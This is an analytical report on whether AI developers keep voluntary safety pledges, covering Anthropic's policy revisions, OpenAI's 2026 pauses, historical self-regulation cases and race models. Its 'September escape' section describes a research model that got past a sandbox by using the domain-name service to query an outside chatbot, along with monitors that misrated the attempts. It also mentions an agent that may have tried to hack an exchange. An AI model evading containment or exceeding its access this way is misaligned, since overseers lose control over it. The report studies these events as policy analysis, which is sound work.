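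The higher levels would have been much harder to meet. Anthropic had left the safeguards for ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It expected that one company might be unable to achieve some of them alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time they were needed. By 2026 it saw little sign of such help. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest standard of security for model weights, meant to keep out the world's most capable hackers, "currently not possible". If Anthropic had kept its old promise and reached a level that required such security, it might have had to stop until a government helped.

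Anthropic also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

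Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told Time magazine it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment. The new version of the policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to publish safety goals, which the company calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and to publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months.

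Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause depends on how far ahead of its competitors it is. The appendix on competitors in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to delay development if it is well ahead and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only until its lead is gone. A company two months ahead could therefore have to delay for about two months, while one level with its rivals would not have to delay at all. Anthropic's reason, quoted in Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026), is that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

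Anthropic lost no time or revenue by dropping the promise, but it did lose trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. A board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison is awkward for Anthropic, because Odysseus had himself tied to the mast knowing that he would judge badly once he heard the Sirens.

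A better defence of Anthropic is that it could have kept its promise to pause and defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so loosely that it could always comply, but it thought this would betray the spirit of the policy. Withdrawing the promise openly was more honest than keeping an empty one, and outsiders could at least see it happen. But Anthropic kept the promise while it was easy to keep and withdrew it before reaching the levels where it might have had to stop. By 26 May, Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy.

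### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required safeguards during development for any model that reached a "Critical" level of dangerous ability, but let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a less careful rival released a high-risk system. AiNews reports that OpenAI would do so only after checking rigorously that the rival had changed the risks.

OpenAI's promises were tested by its own models, not by a rival. The company had already found that a model built to work alone for very long periods was behaving in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. It paused access to the model, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and restored access. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 7 August, the company determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level of cyberattack capability.

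OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each one before letting it resume. It later stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

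OpenAI also aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm was false. If they could not, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a job that once needed five machines now needs six. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for this. OpenAI also acknowledged that the tighter security meant great cost and delay for its research. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down.

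Fortune (2026) pointed out a weakness in the plan. The monitors rely partly on models' written reasoning, which research by Anthropic and others has found does not always accurately reflect what a model is trying to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company knew this and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to lie in their reasoning.

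Of these episodes, this one comes closest to a company keeping a written promise under pressure. OpenAI saw signs that a model had reached a threshold and restricted the model's development, as its framework required. It had the opportunity to loosen its requirements but did not. However, some Astra training that met the new security rules continued, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after deciding that Astra might be at the Critical level. The framework allowed this if the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were.

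The pressure continued after the launch. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be hard to reach. Customers did not seem to hold the summer's delays against the company. Use of Astra was so heavy that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

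### The September escape

About a month after OpenAI introduced its new rules, a model got past them. On 20 September, the company gave a research model some clues from a blog post and asked it to identify the author without using the live internet. Zinner (2026) reports in *What Would It Take to Restart?* that the model's search tool kept returning irrelevant material, so the model tried the major search engines directly and found them blocked. It then found that it could still reach the service that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used that service to send questions to a public chatbot.

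The model tested the route by asking for the capital of France. After the chatbot answered "Paris", the model sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues about the author, and the other four were about how to search the web, fetch pages or find another way out. The model never identified the author.

The harm was trivial, but the response was much slower than OpenAI had promised in August. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone was investigating three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued, and staff became confused about whether it should have stopped. Someone ended it manually about two and a half hours after the alert, although the August rule had allowed half an hour.

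The experiment had a safety case, a written argument for why OpenAI could run it safely. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, because the model did reach the internet. The monitors caught this run, but when OpenAI reviewed its records, it found other requests that the monitors had rated as less serious than they were. If a request reached the internet but brought back nothing useful, the monitors sometimes classified it as a failed attempt to get out.

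OpenAI stopped the run. It then halted "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October, eleven days after the escape.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but launched new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models that same week (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

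OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and to start a fresh run. Zinner points out that the model escaped even though its training had already been penalising this kind of escape. On 28 September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

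Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concluded that the August improvements had not been enough. He reported that Transluce, an independent research organisation, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this. Zinner objects that the company that lost control of a system also decided when it was safe to start again.

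Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less worried. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that preventing such failures was "as simple as engineering", and that a company should find the cause, fix it and improve its process. But he thought AI companies did too little of this engineering. He said Nvidia devotes 80% of its effort to checking its designs, while the AI companies do roughly the reverse. He also welcomed outside auditors.

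OpenAI answered its critics on 18 November by publishing another set of rules, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Under these rules, the company trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test their containment. It reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

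Thirty-five seconds is far better than two and a half hours, but it covers only the time after somebody gives the order to stop. Much of the delay in September came before the order, while staff were unsure whether the run should stop, and a faster switch does not shorten that. OpenAI also needs a clear rule about who must use the switch and when, and it had said in August that it was working on one.

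### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the events of the previous few months had convinced him that investing in preventing risks was no longer enough, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly. By then, Anthropic had no promise requiring it to slow down alone.

Anthropic still had a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which counted as met if the company observed such a speed-up or expected one. In a securities filing on 10 November, shortly before its shares went on sale to the public, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Before February, the company would have had to pause if it reached a threshold without the required safeguards, but now it could decide for itself what to do.

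On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

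Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers got better at catching misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving models' capabilities to work on alignment and security, and it was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will now wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this wait as an experiment. It is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

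Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors do not seem to have minded. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion. Share prices move for many reasons, but a rise that large is hard to reconcile with the company having made a painful sacrifice.

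The six-week delay may also have little effect on the pace of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start the run later with better methods.

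Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait, because it applies to every new frontier model. The group estimates that keeping to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay Anthropic's full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These estimates come from a model with many uncertain assumptions, so the comparison between the two measures is more useful than the exact figures. Lifland welcomed both but thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress.

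Other critics doubted the company as a whole. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop the pause. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

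Anthropic's defenders usually reply that a company that did not mean what it said would not keep making sacrifices for it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) made a similar argument, citing both the delay and the transfer of researchers. Another asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and been about to use its computing power for the later stages of their training anyway. A third thought that if the company were using the delay as cover, an employee would expose it.

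A delay is evidence of good faith only to the extent that it requires a sacrifice an insincere company would refuse to make. The six weeks are weak evidence by that standard, given the rise in the share price and Lifland's estimate. Moving more than 100 people, including senior ones, off the work that makes models more capable is better evidence, because Anthropic gives up what they would have produced. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't do the right thing, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances.

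The good-faith argument also does not rebut the statement's main charge, because Anthropic could sincerely want to be careful and still be racing to build self-improving AI. By early December the six weeks had not passed, and nobody could know whether Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety work fell short in January.

### Whether any company has given up a system for good

OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that they will stop some of their work for days or weeks. This has some value, because a company that had never stopped a training run might not know how to, and OpenAI found faults in its procedures by trying. But each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and neither had to give up its place among the leading developers.

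The research model that escaped on 20 September is the best candidate for a system abandoned because its developer could not control it. OpenAI permanently ended the model's training and gave up its weights because containment had failed. But it planned a new training run to replace the model with one at least as capable.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a weaker candidate. Beaumont says OpenAI delayed the model, while Gangwar, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the company cancelled it. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, and that model cheated less than any other in Gray Swan's tests. If the improvement is real, holding back the earlier version was sensible and the company lost little by it.

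No developer is publicly known to have abandoned a frontier system because it could not be controlled and then declined to build another like it. A company might have done so in secret, since it would have reasons to hide both what the system could do and how it had failed. Or perhaps no company has yet had to make that choice. People regained control after each of the known incidents, so the developers could treat the problem as one that better engineering would solve. Huang told Klein that the answer would be "we have to shut the labs down" only if the companies found no way to contain their experiments. No company has said it has reached that point.

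## Studies of how voluntary promises have fared

The records of Anthropic and OpenAI cover only a few decisions at two companies. A larger sample is the sixteen companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, most of them in 2023. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated sound and pictures. None of the eight was a promise to stop building anything. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what the companies had done by the end of 2024.

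### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published. They disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, often because a commitment was vague, and the whole team then settled those cases.

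The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed last, got four points (13%).

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero on all three questions, none got all three points, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the average could not exceed 21% when the other five companies got at most two points each.) The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34% and eight companies scored zero.

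These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company can score zero despite guarding its weights well if it publishes nothing about its security, or score a point for publishing a good security policy that it ignores. Secrecy might explain some of the zeros for security, since describing defences in detail can help a thief. It is a poor explanation for the missing rewards, because people have to know about a reward before it can prompt them to report anything.

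High scores can also be misleading. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, but Wang and colleagues gave the points to the half that made no models producing either. All sixteen published their models' capabilities, but they had commercial reasons to do so. Wang and colleagues also did not estimate what the companies would have done without the commitments, so even OpenAI's score of 83% does not show that the commitments changed anything.

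### The Seoul promise and the AI Safety Index

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of the twenty signatories as having published one. The twenty include four companies that joined after the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six signatories have not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are IBM, which only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's list is undated, but Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

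Publishing a document is much easier than abandoning a model, so twelve out of twenty is a poor result. The published frameworks also vary in quality. The index's reviewers found that even leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

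| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

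The last column covers each company's plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, and it has the worst grades of any area.

OpenAI scored 83% in one study and got a C in the other because Wang and colleagues asked whether companies had done what they promised, while the index's experts judged whether what companies do is good enough. A company that promised little can keep every promise and still get a poor grade in the index.

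The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. All four (counting Google DeepMind as part of Google) were among the six highest scorers on the White House commitments, so companies with some of the best public records of taking precautions still retreated from pledges to pause. Those pledges are much closer to a promise not to build uncontrollable AI than the White House commitments are.

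The index has several weaknesses. The institute assumes that companies' official reports are true, and it keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its experts share its concerns. Those concerns could make all the grades too harsh, but they are less likely to explain why Anthropic scored so much higher than xAI.

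Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

### Chemical companies with and without a promise

Neither study compares companies that made a promise with similar companies that did not. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) makes that comparison for the American chemical industry. The industry's main trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a decade in which the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The best-known cause of this decline was the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people.

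Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets for reducing pollution, much as the Seoul signatories set their own thresholds. The programme let companies assess their own progress without outside checks, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

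American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could compare members with other companies. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated what a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit, and counted a plant as dirtier than expected if it emitted more.

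Members were dirtier than comparable companies at the start and then improved more slowly. The second result is less certain, because it stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies that their data did not capture. That version of the test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The results therefore give no sign that the programme sped up its members' improvement, but they are too weak to show that the programme slowed it.

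The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same years. Anyone looking only at the members would have seen great progress and might have credited the programme. The same mistake is easy to make with AI companies' scores on the White House commitments, because those scores have no comparison group.

King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined for protection. If careful and careless companies all sign the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart, and a careless company can point to its membership after an accident. An AI company's signature is no better a guide to how careful it is. Anthropic, xAI and Mistral all signed the Seoul commitments, and the index's experts gave one of them the highest overall grade and the other two failing grades.

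Responsible Care has changed since the 2000 study. The industry said it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with helping the programme achieve its promise. The 2000 findings therefore apply to the programme's early years, when nobody outside checked it, and are not evidence of whether the later version reduced pollution.

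King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had the support of a government regulator. It twice gave its assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and regulation reduced competition between them. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who can find out what a company is doing and have no stake in it.

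### The pause on recombinant DNA research

Scientists have sometimes asked one another not to do dangerous work at all, which is closer to what AI developers promise. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* traces the 1974 call for a pause to an experiment that cloned an animal gene this way, which raised the possibility that someone would also clone genes for toxins or cancer.

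In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one would insert genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into DNA that copies itself, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into such DNA.

Any laboratory that had mastered the technique could have carried on, and the committee had no power to punish it. Many scientists protested, yet the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Scientists get credit for experiments by publishing them, and publication would have exposed a breach. A laboratory could still have worked in secret and published later, so the library's account is good evidence that nobody broke the pause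 openly but weaker evidence that nobody broke it secretly.

To keep the promise, scientists paused certain experiments for about seven months while other research continued. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated risk. The restrictions were then loosened, and in December 1978, less than five years after the promise, revised American guidelines suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them (*Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). Previously, the burden of proof had been on those who wanted to go ahead.

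The pause shows that competing scientists can all wait for a short time. They never had to give up the technique, and they knew a conference was coming where they could argue for starting again.

### The refusal to create mirror life

In a more recent request, which has no planned end, 38 scientists argued in December 2024 that nobody should make a mirror bacterium (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse.

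The scientists reasoned that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering much of a defence. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might not be able to digest it. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Despite their uncertainty, they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create mirror life, as Suleyman did in 2025 for AI that might escape control.

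They also rejected the compromise reached at Asilomar. Laboratories could make a mirror bacterium that depends on a nutrient not found in nature, but it might evolve to live without the nutrient, or somebody might make a mistake. Once the bacterium existed, it would also be fairly easy for someone else to remove the safeguard. It is likewise fairly easy to remove the safeguards from an AI model whose weights are stolen or published.

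Nobody can yet break the promise not to create mirror life. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to create it in ten to thirty years. Any sufficiently advanced laboratory could then try, perhaps with a government's support. In addition to the promise, Adamala and colleagues recommend that funders refuse to pay for such work and that rules prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or set of proteins. They also suggest monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks, since sales records might reveal a defector years before it produced a living cell. A well-funded secret programme that made its own ingredients would be harder to spot.

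For some of the scientists, this meant giving up a goal of their own, because they had won a $3 million American government grant in 2019 to design and build mirror cells (Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). But the authors expected little practical benefit from mirror bacteria, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them. They recommended no new restrictions on research into those molecules.

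The refusal to create mirror life still stands, but nobody has tested it. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the biologist John Glass, one of the 38, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees", and adds that prevention is proving harder than it sounds. Supporters of the refusal argue in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" and that governments need to turn it into lasting policy.

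### Conditions under which promises held

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | How a breach would show | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Mostly moderate | Often only if the company disclosed it | None | Public evidence for 53% of points |
| Seoul promise to publish a framework | Very low | The document would be missing | Bad publicity | 12 of 20 published |
| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | Up to each company | In emissions data, after much analysis | Expulsion, never used | Members improved no faster than others |
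| Nuclear industry programme | Potentially high | Assessments by the industry body | Shutdown by the regulator | Judged highly successful |
| Pause on recombinant DNA | Some experiments for about seven months | Publication of the results | Disapproval of other scientists | No breach on record |
| Refusal to create mirror life | A distant goal with limited benefits | Purchases, grants, publications | Proposed | Untested |

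Six cases cannot isolate the effect of any one condition, especially since several conditions tend to occur together. The nuclear programme, for instance, had good information, a powerful regulator and little competition. But the cases count against some simple explanations. Visibility alone is not enough, since not all twenty Seoul signatories published frameworks, even though anyone can see when one is missing. Formal penalties are not always necessary either, since the scientists of 1974 kept their promise without facing any. But they were giving up very little, and their careers depended on the good opinion of the colleagues they would have defied.

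AI developers' short pauses in 2026 resemble the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research, because OpenAI and Anthropic both expected to start again. The record of that research gives some reason to think that companies can keep a promise to pause temporarily, but no reason to expect them to keep a promise to stop for good.

A permanent refusal would be more like the one on mirror life, but much more expensive. The mirror-life scientists gave up something that nobody could yet make and that they thought had few uses, whereas an AI developer would have to give up its most valuable product when it was nearly finished or already working. In the table, no promise known to have been kept required a company to do that.

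Outsiders can see more of what AI developers do than they could a few years ago. Embedded assessors at Anthropic come close to King and Lenox's informed outsiders. The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades partly to put pressure on companies' reputations, though a company that cares little about its reputation can ignore a bad grade. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and xAI did not answer the institute's latest survey, though it had answered earlier ones.

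Penalties are also starting to appear. The index lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that are in force or due to take effect, along with the European Union's code of practice for AI. A law requiring companies to follow their own published frameworks would let outsiders punish a breach. But it would not stop a company from rewriting its framework before it had to keep a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

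The mirror-life scientists could also ask funders to withhold money, because building a mirror bacterium would probably require a large grant. For AI developers, the equivalent funders are investors, who have mostly paid for faster progress. They supplied $81 billion when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, nine days after the company told them it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

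## Whether one company's refusal lowers the risk while rivals continue

If one AI developer stops, its investors, customers and staff can move to a rival. A developer that keeps its promise not to build an uncontrollable system therefore removes only its own part of the danger. Whether anyone is safer depends on how the other developers respond, which economists and philosophers have studied using simple models of competition.

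### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; a version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of caution from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its caution, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the winner's caution, and if it doesn't work safely, it causes a disaster. For example, a winner with a caution of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

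Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team with caution s that cuts it by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, where μ is the range of possible skill. Winning instead of losing to an equally cautious rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, which costs ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

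s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its caution alone, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 1, so that the range of skill matters as much as the range of caution, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

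| What teams know about skill | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and in this table so do extra teams. Surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is unskilled has more reason to cut corners on safety, as does a leader who knows a rival is close behind.

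No team in the model can refuse to race, but comparing races of different sizes suggests that a refusal would lower the risk much more when there are fewer teams. If the teams are hostile and nobody knows anyone's skill, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 75% when one of five teams drops out. It falls from 50% to zero when one of two drops out, because the remaining team has nobody to beat.

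A team's departure can even raise the risk. If teams know only their own skill, e is 0.5 and skill matters far more than caution (μ = 5), the chance of disaster is 1.6% with three teams and 3% with two. Only unskilled teams take risks in this case, and the best of three teams is less likely to be unskilled than the better of two.

The model's main limitation for judging a refusal is that it gives all teams the same attitude to risk, so it cannot represent a careful company leaving the race to careless ones. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that an AI may need some kinds of safety to work in the real world at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The objection is a good one for agents, since an agent that deletes customers' files is of little use to them. The model also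 assumes that no team considers a disaster worse than a bitter rival's success, although a real disaster could kill the team.

### Two companies deciding whether to build

In a smaller example, two companies must each decide whether to build a system they may not be able to control. Either company can refuse, and a disaster can be worse than losing.

- If both refuse, each gets 40 from selling safer products.
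- If both build, there is a 30% chance of catastrophe. Otherwise they share the market and get 50 each.
- If only one builds, the chance of catastrophe is 25%, because the builder has nobody to race. Otherwise the builder gets 100 and the other company gets 0.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose each company loses 200 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. A company that builds alone then has an expected payoff of 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 200 = 25. The other results are calculated the same way.

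| | Rival refuses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company refuses | 40 | −50 |
| Company builds | 25 | −25 |

Each company does best by doing whatever its rival does. If q is the probability that the rival refuses, refusing is worth 40q − 50(1 − q) and building is worth 25q − 25(1 − q), so refusing is better when q is above 0.625. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because a company that wants to refuse needs assurance that the other will too. With these payoffs, a company should build if it thinks its rival has a 50% chance of refusing, but refuse if it thinks the chance is 80%.

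Assurance does not help if each company loses only 100 in a catastrophe. Building alone is then worth 50, compared with 40 if both refuse, and building alongside the rival is worth 5, compared with −25 for refusing alone. Each company therefore does better by building, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither built. With these payoffs, assurance works only if each company's loss from a catastrophe is between 140 and 700. Below 140, a company builds whatever its rival does, and above 700, it refuses whatever its rival does.

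A company's decision depends on the harm it takes into account, which may be much less than the harm to everyone. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however many other people a catastrophe harms. Two companies could therefore both go ahead with a system whose risks to humanity far outweigh its benefits, even if each judged its own interests correctly.

This example assumes that a lone refusal lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 25%. If the remaining company would be reckless enough to have a 35% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself, the refusal would raise the risk.

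### Leaving the lead to a less careful rival

Companies usually object to refusing alone because less careful rivals would continue, and Anthropic relied on this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. Suppose a careful developer would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built the system first, a careless one would have a 40% chance, and each is equally likely to be first. The overall risk is 25%, but it rises to 40% if the careful developer withdraws and the careless one carries on as before. Withdrawing lowers the risk only if it makes the careless developer careful enough to bring its own risk below 25%.

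One company's refusal might lower the risk by easing the pressure on the others to hurry, but only if they have no other close rivals. According to Parekh, who writes a newsletter for technology investors, Amodei thinks that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and that China is seldom more than a year behind them. If one American company quit, the others would race as hard as before. If all of them stopped, Chinese developers might catch up within about a year, or more slowly if their progress depends on copying the leaders. Even so, Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

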